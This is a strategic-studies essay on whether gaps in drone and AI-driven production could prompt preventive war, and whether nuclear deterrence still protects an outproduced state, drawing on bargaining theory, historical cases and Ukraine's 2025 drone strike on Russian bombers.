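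## Does a widening gap give either side a reason to attack early?

A country that is falling behind in production has a rational reason to attack early only if its chances of winning a war are about to drop sharply and fighting would not do it too much harm. The country in front usually gains by waiting, unless it expects its rival to catch up. In past arms races, both leading and lagging governments have been tempted to attack early, but many shifts in power have passed without war.

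### The bargaining theory of war

War destroys lives and wealth, so rivals who understood their prospects should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) examines what prevents them from reaching one.

Suppose two countries dispute a shipping route that will earn $1 billion a year for the next ten years. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side $1 billion and give the winner all the revenue. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $10 billion − $1 billion = $4 billion to each country. Their combined $8 billion is $2 billion less than the route is worth, so any division that gives each country between $4 billion and $6 billion is better for both than fighting.

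Fearon concludes that rational governments fail to reach deals they would both prefer to war for two main reasons. They may know things about their own strength that they cannot convincingly reveal, or one of them may be unable to make a credible promise to keep the deal later. He attributes preventive war to the second problem.

### Why the stronger side's promises fail

Now suppose the first country builds drones more slowly than the second, so its chance of winning is 0.5 this year but 0.2 from next year on. Fighting now is still worth 4. Fighting next year would be worth only 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8 over the remaining nine years, so the rival could offer the first country 0.8 at that point and expect it to accept. Even if the rival hands over all of this year's revenue to prevent an attack, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 to the first country, so it does better by attacking now.

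Both countries would prefer war to be avoided through a deal in which the faster producer kept making concessions after it had become stronger. But the faster producer would have no reason to keep its word once the slower one could no longer threaten it, and no court or police force could compel it to.

The rival might not press its advantage so hard. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out the most it could credibly promise. The rival will never accept less than it could get by fighting, which next year will be 0.8 × 9 − 1 = 6.2. That leaves at most 2.8 of the remaining 9 for the slower producer, so peace could be worth up to 3.8 to it. Attacking now is worth 4, so no believable promise can prevent the war.

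Powell shows that, in general, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Here the faster producer could secure 4 by fighting this year or 6.2 by fighting next year. This gain of 2.2 exceeds the 2 that the two sides would save by not fighting.

A more expensive war changes the answer. The table gives the slower producer's payoffs, assuming that its rival concedes everything this year.

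| Cost of war to each side | Fighting now | Peace, if the rival later presses its full advantage | Peace, if the rival later takes only what it could get by fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 7.8 |

If the loss from war is 1, the slower producer attacks whatever its rival promises. If the loss is 3, its choice depends on how much restraint it expects from its rival. If the loss is 5, it prefers even the harshest peace to war. The risk of nuclear retaliation could push the loss far above 5.

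The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the slower producer's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.2 over six years, in steps of 0.05, its rival could pay it enough out of each year's revenue to keep the peace that year. War would never be the better choice, even if it cost only 1.

In Fearon's theory, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling more of the region's oil would have given it bargaining power over a country that depended on imports. A slower drone producer might likewise expect to give up ports, fishing grounds or trade rights one demand at a time.

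Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how such a war could end. If the rising side's promises can't be trusted before the war, they can't be trusted after it, unless the fighting has removed the source of its growing strength. A country that attacks because of its rival's factories therefore has to destroy those factories for good, take them over or be ready to attack again.

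### Which side has the motive?

The theory applies most directly to a slower producer that starts with more weapons. In the earlier production model, a country that builds 100,000 machines a month can hold off a rival that builds 200,000 only while it has at least 1 million more machines than the rival. If it has 2.5 million machines and the rival has 1 million, its lead of 1.5 million shrinks by 100,000 a month. The slower producer would win a war that began in the next five months and lose one that began later.

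A real government could not predict the date of the change so exactly, because it would have to guess at losses, hit rates and defences. This uncertainty makes an early attack less attractive, because the government would see its chances falling gradually, and gradual declines leave more room for a deal. It may also struggle to build such a lead if stored drones go out of date within months.

The faster producer normally gains from delay, so it has good reason to offer concessions while it is still vulnerable. This changes if it expects its lead to peak. In the earlier example of a shared shortage of motors, the rival starts to catch up once the faster producer reaches the limit on its output. If old drones also lose their value soon, the faster producer's military advantage shrinks, and it, rather than its rival, has a reason to attack early.

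Powell also describes a motive for war that doesn't require a sudden change in power. A country may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find the expense too great. In his model, at least one side prefers war whenever fighting would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than the two sides spend on arming. This result assumes that moving first brings no advantage and that both sides care greatly about the future.

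Unequal growth could raise this burden quickly. Suppose a country feels safe only if it builds at least half as many weapons as its rival. The rival's weapons output doubles every year, while the country's economy doubles every two years. If weapon prices stay the same, the share of its economy that the country must spend on them rises from 5 percent to 20 percent in four years.

### Why factories would be early targets

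Destroying a rival's factories slows every later delivery, instead of reducing its stock once as destroying its weapons does. In the production model, halving the faster side's output would help the slower side as much as having another 1 million machines.

Striking the faster side's factories may only delay the slower side's defeat. If both sides begin with 1 million machines and the faster one needs six months to repair its factories, the two forces stay level for those six months. The faster side then returns to full output and wins about 13 months later, which is how long it would have taken without the strike. The delay helps the slower side only if it can use the time to build more factories, find allies or negotiate.

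Robot factories that build more robot factories would complicate the decision to attack early. Destroying half of an industry that doubles every year sets it back one year. If the industry doubles every three months, the same damage sets it back only three months. But if both countries' industries grow at the same rate, the strike also permanently halves the size of the target's industry relative to the attacker's, so a side that expected very fast growth might still think the attack worthwhile.

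Vulnerable factories can also give both sides a reason to strike first. In the shipping route example, if whoever bombs the other's factories first wins 65 percent of the time, striking first is worth 0.65 × 10 − 1 = 5.5 to either country. A stable deal would have to give each at least 5.5, or 11 in total, but the route is worth only 10. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such a stark choice. He did not find them reasoning this way even in July 1914, when many believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of possible deals, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

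How well a strike on weapons production would work depends partly on how many sites it has to destroy. An enemy would struggle to find and destroy enough of Ukraine's many small drone workshops. Plants that make motors, magnets or jet engines are probably better targets because there are fewer of them, but many of those that supply Russia and Ukraine are in China, which neither is likely to bomb. Destroying factories also wouldn't eliminate weapons already in storage, and Iran kept launching drones under heavy American bombing in 2026.

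### Hidden surge capacity

A government can count a rival's weapons more easily than it can judge how many the rival could build. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in arms, which states can make or avoid. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only when its rival can no longer prevent it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

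In the shipping route example, a little evidence of construction might be enough to deter a buildup. Suppose the two countries start with an even split, worth 5 to each over ten years. One considers building extra factories that would cut the other's chance of winning a war to 0.2. If the other can see the construction and would attack in response, the builder gets 4 from war instead of 5 from peace, so it does not build.

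If the builder can hide the factories, the other country must decide whether to attack without knowing if its rival is building. Peace is worth 5 if the rival is not building, but only 1.3 if it is (half of this year's revenue plus 0.8 from later years). An attack now is worth 4. The country should therefore attack if it thinks the chance of secret construction is above 27 percent, even though its rival may well be innocent. If the war would cost each side only 0.5, a 16 percent chance would be enough. Cheap, effective strikes would therefore make mistaken wars more likely. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they believed it had hidden weapons programmes, and inspectors later found no stockpiles.

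A rival's capacity to build armed drones is hard to estimate, because a factory that makes camera drones can switch to armed ones. Outside estimates of Chinese capacity already differ enormously, and the quality of the software is even harder to judge. Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images can reveal a rival's military equipment and the rough capacity of its data centres, but not which algorithms run inside them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that rivals may therefore disagree about the balance of power and go to war, each expecting to win.

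A country with hidden capacity might reveal it to try to prevent such a war. Fearon uses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan to explain why this is difficult. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders thought Japan too weak to attack. Japan knew its own army and Russia's weaknesses much better than the Russians did. But Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply said it was strong, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Similarly, a drone producer could best prove its capacity by showing where its factories are and how they get their parts, but this would help an enemy attack them.

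### Preventive war over advanced AI

If AI comes to run the factories, a state might attack its rival's AI projects before the extra weapons exist. Burdette and Demelash (2025) study the danger of war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. After examining three scenarios, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

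Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders. Each has a counterpart in drone production:

- **The expected shift in power.** Imitation has kept Ukraine and Russia roughly level in small drones, but a self-expanding robot industry could produce a large and fast shift.
- **How well an attack would work.** A few large plants make better targets than hundreds of workshops.
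- **What an attack would cost.** This includes retaliation and the loss of trade, as well as the fighting itself.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A government that expects its rival to attack or make extreme demands later has less to lose by fighting now.

According to the passages Clark quotes, the danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will keep the lead. The industrial explosion described by Davidson and Hadshar could meet all these conditions. Slower adoption would give rivals time to catch up and would weaken the motive to attack. Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that a rival cannot stop AI development by destroying a few sites. Drone makers could protect their factories in the same way, though this would make production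 somewhat less efficient.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs may matter more than the facts. Even if no AI could disarm a rival in a single blow, fear that a rival's AI was about to do so could lead a state to attack.

Delaney thinks that if only one country developed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, it would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, but a reader who had also investigated the question put the chance below 10 percent. Another reader expected rivals to see advanced AI mostly as a harmless commercial product, but said this might change if a major power built huge armies of robots. Mass-produced autonomous weapons could therefore alarm a rival more than the AI behind them does, because they are easier to see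 and their purpose is obvious.

An attack would also be hard to carry out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would be unreliable, partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. A growing gap in drone output has no such threshold either, so a government could keep putting off an attack until it had lost the opportunity.

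Governments have options short of open war. They can stop selling parts, as China did when it blacklisted Skydio, or turn to cyberattacks and sabotage. Mueller points out that a covert attacker may escape punishment because the victim cannot prove who did it. Such measures would usually slow a rival's production only for a while, but states would lose much less by using them than by going to war, so they will probably try them first. Promises of restraint could also help, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that they would work best when rivals are worried but still uncertain about what a leader in AI would do.

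### How often do power shifts lead to war?

Preventive motives have contributed to many wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Taylor's claim covers only the shifts in power that ended in war. The United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial power in the late 19th century, and China overtook the United States in manufacturing around 2010. Neither shift led to war between the two countries.

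From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly. One case cannot refute Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies, which concerns relative likelihood, but it shows that a state can let even a very valuable monopoly end without attacking.

Britain and France also held back in the 1930s while Germany rearmed, although they would have faced a much weaker opponent had they attacked early. Powell stresses how uncertain they were about Hitler's aims. They made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him, and it took Germany's occupation of what was left of Czechoslovakia to convince British leaders that they could not. Unlike uncertainty about a rival's strength, which can encourage an attack, uncertainty about its intentions can delay one, even when delay turns out to be a mistake.

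### Germany and Russia before 1914

The arms race before the First World War is a good test of the theory because German leaders expected Russia's forces to outgrow their own. Russia planned to complete a large expansion of its army in 1917 and was building railways to bring troops to its western border faster. Fearon reports that fear of this growth was one reason German leaders were willing to risk a general war in 1914.

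Much of the German case fits this argument. Even without expecting an invasion, German leaders could fear that a stronger Russia would follow a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint there to avoid being attacked, but the promise would have achieved little because Austria-Hungary could not have enforced it once Russia was stronger.

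The theory explains the timing of the war less well. Germany did not attack in 1905, when Russia was much weaker after losing its war with Japan, although German leaders may not have foreseen how fast Russia would recover. In July 1914, they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon therefore finds it hard to argue that fear of decline produced the war by itself. He thinks this fear probably made Germany more willing to gamble, and he cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause war on their own.

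A widening gap in drone production could work in much the same way. It could lead a government to take greater risks in an existing dispute, such as one over an island or a border, though it might not start a war between countries that had no other quarrel. Like the German leaders, the government might expect its rival to back down and find out too late that it was wrong.

The United States faced the choice as the stronger side in 1953, when the Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons but was building more. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying far enough ahead indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider starting a war at the best moment. Powell uses the letter to illustrate how the burden of endless deterrence can become a motive for attack. Eisenhower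 did not attack, and the two countries never went to war with each other, even after the Soviet Union eventually built the larger nuclear arsenal.

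## Do nuclear weapons still protect the side that is outproduced?

Nuclear weapons probably still protect a country's survival and core territory from a rival that builds far more drones, as long as enough of the country's nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Nuclear weapons protect air bases, remote islands and allies much less reliably. Cheap drones have already destroyed nuclear-capable bombers on the ground, but they can do little against missiles in silos or submarines at sea.

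### Why output matters less against a nuclear power

A country that is losing a conventional war can threaten to use nuclear weapons, and the threat is just as frightening however many drones its enemy owns. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, defended this view on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They argue that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more about the outcome and will accept a higher risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on matters it considers vital.

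Suppose conquering a nuclear-armed neighbour would be worth $1 trillion to a country, and nuclear retaliation would cost it $50 trillion. If its drones give it an even chance of winning the conventional war, an attack is worth $500 billion on average, and a 1 percent chance of retaliation cancels that gain. If it builds so many drones that it is certain to win, a 2 percent chance of retaliation cancels the gain. The huge increase in output therefore raises the risk of retaliation worth taking by only one percentage point.

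The defender's nuclear threat also becomes more believable as the attacker nears conquest, because the defender has less left to lose. It is much less believable in a minor dispute.

*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions under which Russia's 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use. They include a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus, and reliable data that a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones has crossed Russia's border. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use in response to a conventional attack only if the attack put the state's existence in jeopardy.

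Ukraine has bombed Russian oil facilities with drones for a long time without a nuclear response, so Russia's published conditions for nuclear use are not automatic triggers. Russia's threats have had more effect on Ukraine's allies than on Ukraine. In their introduction to a journal issue on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe how fear of nuclear use slowed American deliveries of advanced weapons. Ukraine responded by building more of its own long-range drones and cruise missiles.

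### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's Security Service attacked five Russian air bases with first-person-view drones that it had smuggled into Russia and hidden in trucks. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* puts the number of drones at 117. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, operators launched them over Russia's mobile phone network against bases as far away as the Chinese border. OSW, a Warsaw research institute, says that AI software helped guide them. People chose the bases, and there is no clear evidence that the drones chose their own targets.

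Estimates of the damage differ widely. The Security Service of Ukraine, which carried out the attack, gives the largest in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*. American officials gave Reuters a much lower estimate, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* draws on analysts who studied satellite images and the drones' own footage.

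| Who assessed the losses | Aircraft hit, damaged or destroyed |
|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | 41 hit, most of them beyond repair |
| Janes, in Missile Matters | At least 22 destroyed or heavily damaged |
| Analysts, in The Insider | 15 destroyed in satellite images, up to 23 in drone footage |
| American officials, in bne IntelliNews | About 20 hit, of which 10 or 11 destroyed |
| OSW | 12 bombers and a transport plane destroyed or damaged |
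| Kristensen and colleagues | 11 bombers destroyed, one more reportedly damaged |

The count by Kristensen and colleagues is the safest minimum because it is recent and rests on satellite images that others can check. It consists of seven Tu-95 long-range strategic bombers and four shorter-range Tu-22M3s. Ukraine also claimed to have attacked the newer Tu-160, but there is no visual evidence that it destroyed any, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*.

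Russia lost about 12 percent of its strategic bombers in a day, based on the estimate of about 58 in the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. It has built no Tu-95s since 1992. Fakti.bg's *Heavy blows to the heart of the enemy!* reports that two more were heavily damaged at the Engels base in July and August 2026, and that RUSI estimates only 20 to 30 remain in service. Russia has moved most of those to Ukrainka, a base in its Far East, and scattered its Tu-160s.

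The attack hardly affected Russia's ability to retaliate. Bombers account for about 200 of its 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, so Russia would still have almost 1,600 on land-based and submarine missiles even if it lost every bomber. Missile Matters argues that Russia probably never expected its bombers to survive a nuclear war. The bombers mattered more for launching conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine.

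Russia had long warned that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, a Foreign Affairs essay reprinted by Kritik Bakış (2026), treats Ukraine's willingness to ignore this warning as a defeat for nuclear deterrence. Its opening passage suggests that threats of retaliation are weakening and that deterrence by denial may become more valuable. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes more narrowly that such attacks in a local conventional war will not bring a nuclear response, because Russia's doctrine is aimed at the United States and at preventing a global war.

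The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion. Losing some bombers threatened neither Russia's survival nor its second-strike capability, so using nuclear weapons would have gained it little. Russia might respond differently to an attack on other parts of its arsenal. Missile Matters predicts that Russia would see the destruction of a missile submarine in dock as crossing a significant threshold, but nobody has tested that.

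### What would a disarming strike have to destroy?

A disarming strike is a counterforce attack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, AI Frontiers, 2026) lists the requirements. The attacker must keep the enemy from launching when it detects the attack, destroy the enemy's silos, mobile launchers and submarines, and intercept any missiles that survive. The attacker's leaders must also be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Drones could help with some of these tasks.

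| Nuclear force | What protects it | What mass-produced drones could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Dispersal and air defences | Destroy them on the ground |
| Silos | Hardened structures and a quick launch | Very little |
| Mobile launchers | Movement, camouflage and decoys | Search for them and attack any they find |
| Submarines at sea | Quiet engines and the size of the ocean | Help to track them, with much better underwater drones |
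| Command systems | Deep bunkers and duplicate networks | Hit radars, antennas and parked aircraft |

**Silos** are easy to find, but destroying one takes a nearly direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. Even the largest Geran drone carries only a 90-kilogram warhead. It would also take about two hours to fly its full range, while Russia keeps its silo missiles ready to launch within minutes. Agents could hide drones near the silos, as Ukraine did near the air bases, but their small explosive charges would probably do little damage to a structure built to withstand nearby nuclear explosions.

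Among missile forces, mass-produced drones are most likely to threaten mobile launchers. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which are easy to destroy once found. Crews hide them under netting and bridges and in tunnels, and move them at night or beneath cloud. AI could sort through satellite images and intercepted signals to narrow the search. In most public models, the attacker then bombards the remaining area with nuclear warheads. A large enough drone fleet might instead circle over the area and attack each launcher when it appeared.

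Trinkunas and Lin worry about this kind of non-nuclear attack because an attacker might expect the victim to hesitate to answer it with nuclear weapons. But the drones would have to fly deep into Russia or China and stay there for hours, which would give the defender plenty of warning. The defender could also build decoys or cover roads with netting, and neither requires advanced technology.

Finding most of the launchers would not be enough. If there were 100 and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. Raising that to 90 percent would require a 99.9 percent chance against each. These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but one mistake, such as software misclassifying a new decoy as a launcher, could spare dozens at once.

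**Submarines** at sea are harder still to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, which are so quiet that they sometimes fail to hear each other and collide. Russia has about 12 missile submarines with about 704 warheads deployed on them, an average of almost 60 each, so an attacker that missed one submarine could lose dozens of cities.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for the wakes submarines leave on the surface. Pimpale adds that some satellite lasers could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and that underwater drones could then follow them. The search would need enormous numbers of drones, so an advantage in production would help. But today's underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Russian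 and Chinese submarines also tend to stay near home, where their own navies could destroy the drones.

The United States tracked Soviet submarines fairly well between the 1960s and 1980s, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, but it was never able to destroy them all at once. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick's view that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. A 20-year forecast deserves some caution when AI is speeding up research. Submarines in port are much easier to hit, so a government that feared a drone attack would have good reason to keep more at sea.

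**Command systems** connect leaders to these weapons. Drones could reach some of the exposed parts, but not bunkers 700 metres underground. Ukraine says the planes it hit in June 2025 included some used for nuclear command and control. American nuclear command depends on more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to disrupt such a network, perhaps for long enough to attack the missiles. But an attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery.

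Retaliation may not depend on the network. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" containing the prime minister's orders to the commander in case a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack had killed the leadership.

### How much damage would deter an attacker?

An attack that destroyed 90 percent of Russia's deployed strategic warheads would leave about 180. Many academics consider such an attack pointless, because 180 warheads could still devastate the United States. Others, including many American officials over the years, favour "damage limitation". They see an important difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and think a country able to limit its losses can make more believable threats.

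On the academic view, an outproduced country is safe as long as some of its nuclear weapons would survive. But if its rival believes in damage limitation, every mobile launcher that drones could find would weaken the outproduced country's position in a crisis, even though a disarming strike remained impossible. Lalwani doubts that a US president would risk the United States by trusting an AI system to have located every Chinese weapon, since nobody could test its accuracy beforehand.

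### Why are ballistic missiles harder to stop than drones?

The cheap interceptors that stop slow drones would not work against intercontinental missiles, which travel through space at roughly 24,000 kilometres an hour, more than 50 times as fast as a jet-powered Geran. A defender has less than 30 minutes to detect the launch, predict each missile's path and destroy it.

A missile defence also has to tell warheads from decoys. In space there is no air to slow a light object down, so a cheap decoy can follow the same path as a heavy warhead. Missiles can come from unexpected directions, especially when launched from submarines. Israel's Iron Dome looks impressive against short-range rockets aimed at a small country, but that does not show that a continent can stop a large nuclear attack.

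A defense against nuclear warheads also has to stop a larger share of them than a defense against conventional drones does. Ukraine stops about nine in ten conventional Shahed drones. If a country stopped the same share of 700 nuclear warheads, about 70 would still get through.

Suppose instead that 100 warheads are coming and each interceptor has a 75 percent chance of destroying its target. If the defender fires six interceptors at each warhead, 600 in all, there is about a 2 percent chance that at least one warhead gets through. If nine convincing decoys accompany each warhead, the defender needs 6,000 interceptors for the same odds. The calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently, which would not be true if they all had the same flaw.

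Winter-Levy says the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and agents could smuggle a nuclear device across a border much as Ukraine smuggled its drones.

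### Could a lead in AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has prevented disarming strikes. By the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the research and engineering behind military hardware, making the hardware about ten times cheaper. The leading country could then afford large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. Its rival would still pay the old prices for silos and submarines.

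In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. Missile defence becomes worthwhile when the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he predicts would only bring the price down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and a defender that needed several interceptors for each warhead would still spend more than the attacker.

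Even a tenfold cost reduction would be hard to achieve by automating office work. The two American rocket companies Pimpale examines spend 31 to 51 percent of their money on production and the rest on research and administration. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, production would also have to become 70 to 80 percent cheaper. That is possible, because the price of many parts includes a lot of engineering and testing. A satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But the estimate depends on savings throughout the supply chain, where American drone makers have had the most trouble.

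He also suggests that accurate, low-yield warheads could cut deaths in a disarming strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, and so weaken the nuclear taboo. Leaders might still hesitate to start a nuclear war of any size, especially if one surviving submarine could kill millions of their own people.

Rivals would probably see the satellites and interceptors going up before a country could complete these projects, and could build more missiles and decoys in response. Better software for analysing intelligence is more dangerous in this respect, because a country could install it without any outward sign. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress in AI could briefly leave one side's forces vulnerable, but they think political caution and slow-moving military organisations would make that vulnerability hard to exploit.

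A small lead in AI may not be enough to open such a window. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that a country might have to be far ahead to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrent, and points out that rivals could stay close by stealing its AI models or sabotaging its data centres. A lead in drone production would by itself threaten that deterrent even less, because being able to build millions of quadcopters gives a country no special ability to find submarines or stop ballistic missiles.

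### Advancing in steps too small for nuclear war

The stability-instability paradox is the idea that two rivals that can destroy each other with nuclear weapons may feel freer to fight at lower levels, because each expects the other to avoid nuclear war. The standard example is Pakistan. In Trinkunas and Lin's account, its nuclear weapons have so far deterred major Indian retaliation for terrorist attacks by groups that Pakistan sponsors.

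A stronger producer could use this freedom to take what it wants in small steps. Suppose a nuclear power owns ten islands, each worth 1 to it, and would lose 500 in a nuclear war. A threat that carries a 1 percent risk of nuclear war has an expected loss of 5. The country would accept that risk to save all ten islands but not to save one, so its rival could take them one at a time.

The weaker country can make this harder by arranging for the rival's own move to create the danger. For example, it could base nuclear-capable missiles on the islands, so that any attack carried a 1 percent risk of nuclear war. If the rival would also lose 500 in that war, its expected loss from attacking would be 5, and the island is worth only 1. It would do better to leave the island alone, unless it cared much more about the islands than the weaker country did.

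Drones are well suited to limited attacks. A government can use them to destroy one radar station or close one shipping lane without risking a pilot, and a country with high output can repeat the attack every night. Amodei's suggestion that a government might not dare to answer a drone attack with nuclear weapons is most convincing for attacks of this kind, and much less so if the drones are about to take the capital.

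*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls a lead of this kind "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state "project power widely and subdue adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence". The paper distinguishes this from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy. It names next-generation drones as a possible source of subnuclear dominance, along with cyberweapons that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Schmidt has a commercial interest in the subject because he founded the drone maker Perennial Autonomy.

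The distinction is useful, but "subdue" probably overstates what a dominant producer could do to an adversary with nuclear weapons. It might sink its rival's ships, win wars against the rival's partners and force the rival out of disputed areas. But trying to overthrow the rival's government or cut off its food would threaten the kind of interest that states keep nuclear weapons to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain how drones would overcome that deterrent.

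A long series of small steps could also go wrong, because neither side knows exactly where the other's limit is. For instance, outside observers cannot tell whether Russia's nuclear doctrine covers the parts of Ukraine it claims to have annexed. A stronger producer could cross such a limit while expecting only another protest, and automated forces might leave leaders less time to correct the mistake.

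### Can "swarm deterrence" defeat a nuclear power?

Some writers argue the reverse, that mass-produced drones could protect a country from a nuclear-armed enemy. Global Security Review's *The Swarm Matrix* (2026) describes an emerging doctrine of "swarm deterrence", under which a state that can mass-produce, launch and replace enough munitions "may be able to guarantee victory against both conventional and nuclear threats". The state would launch from dispersed, hidden sites and keep manufacturing under bombardment.

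The part of this claim about conventional war has some support. Ukraine has held off a much larger nuclear power, and Iran kept launching drones through weeks of American air strikes. But neither country has stopped its enemy from bombing it, so "guarantee" is too strong even for conventional war.

The article claims that nuclear weapons would do less damage to a swarm force, which has no large bases or troop concentrations to hit. That may be true on the battlefield, but a nuclear-armed enemy could instead threaten cities, ports or power stations, and a country cannot disperse its population as it disperses drone workshops. The article later says that swarms do not replace a strategic nuclear deterrent, which contradicts its opening claim. It also says that a swarm attack that crippled a nuclear power's command systems could provoke the nuclear strike it was meant to prevent.

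### How weakness could bring nuclear use closer

A country that cannot match its rival's output may rely more on nuclear weapons. Russia has about 1,794 non-strategic warheads, which are mainly for shorter-range use, and keeps them partly to offset NATO's stronger conventional forces. Kristensen and colleagues expect these weapons to become at least as important to Russia after its losses in Ukraine. So far their number has not grown much, although American commanders predicted a large increase in 2020.

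*Russia's May 2026 Nuclear Exercise* (Schneider, 2026) notes that Russia held the exercise while it was doing badly in Ukraine. But states do not make nuclear threats only when they are weak. President Putin also raised the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces in the first days of the invasion, when he had apparently expected a quick victory.

If drones threatened the nuclear weapons themselves, a government would have reasons to take greater risks with them. Trinkunas and Lin list several changes it might make:

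- It could lower the threshold for nuclear use, so that it threatened to use its weapons earlier in a losing war.
- It could plan to launch on warning, before the attack had destroyed its missiles, and so risk launching because of a false alarm.
- It could give commanders in the field authority to launch, in case an attack killed the leaders or cut their communications.

Russia's current arrangements are more restrictive. Kristensen and colleagues report that an order from Putin needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. If a government replaced such a system with one in which any of ten commanders could launch alone, an enemy would find it much harder to prevent retaliation. But if each commander had a one in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1 percent.

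Other precautions carry similar risks. A crew that drives its mobile launcher faster to escape drones is more likely to crash, and a submarine that communicates less often to avoid being found is harder to call back. A country with secure submarines has less need for these measures, because it can wait to see whether an attack is real.

These dangers can arise even if the drones cannot carry out a disarming strike. A government that fears such a strike could delegate launch authority or move to launch on warning years before its rival had the means, or even the intention, to attempt one.

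### States without nuclear weapons

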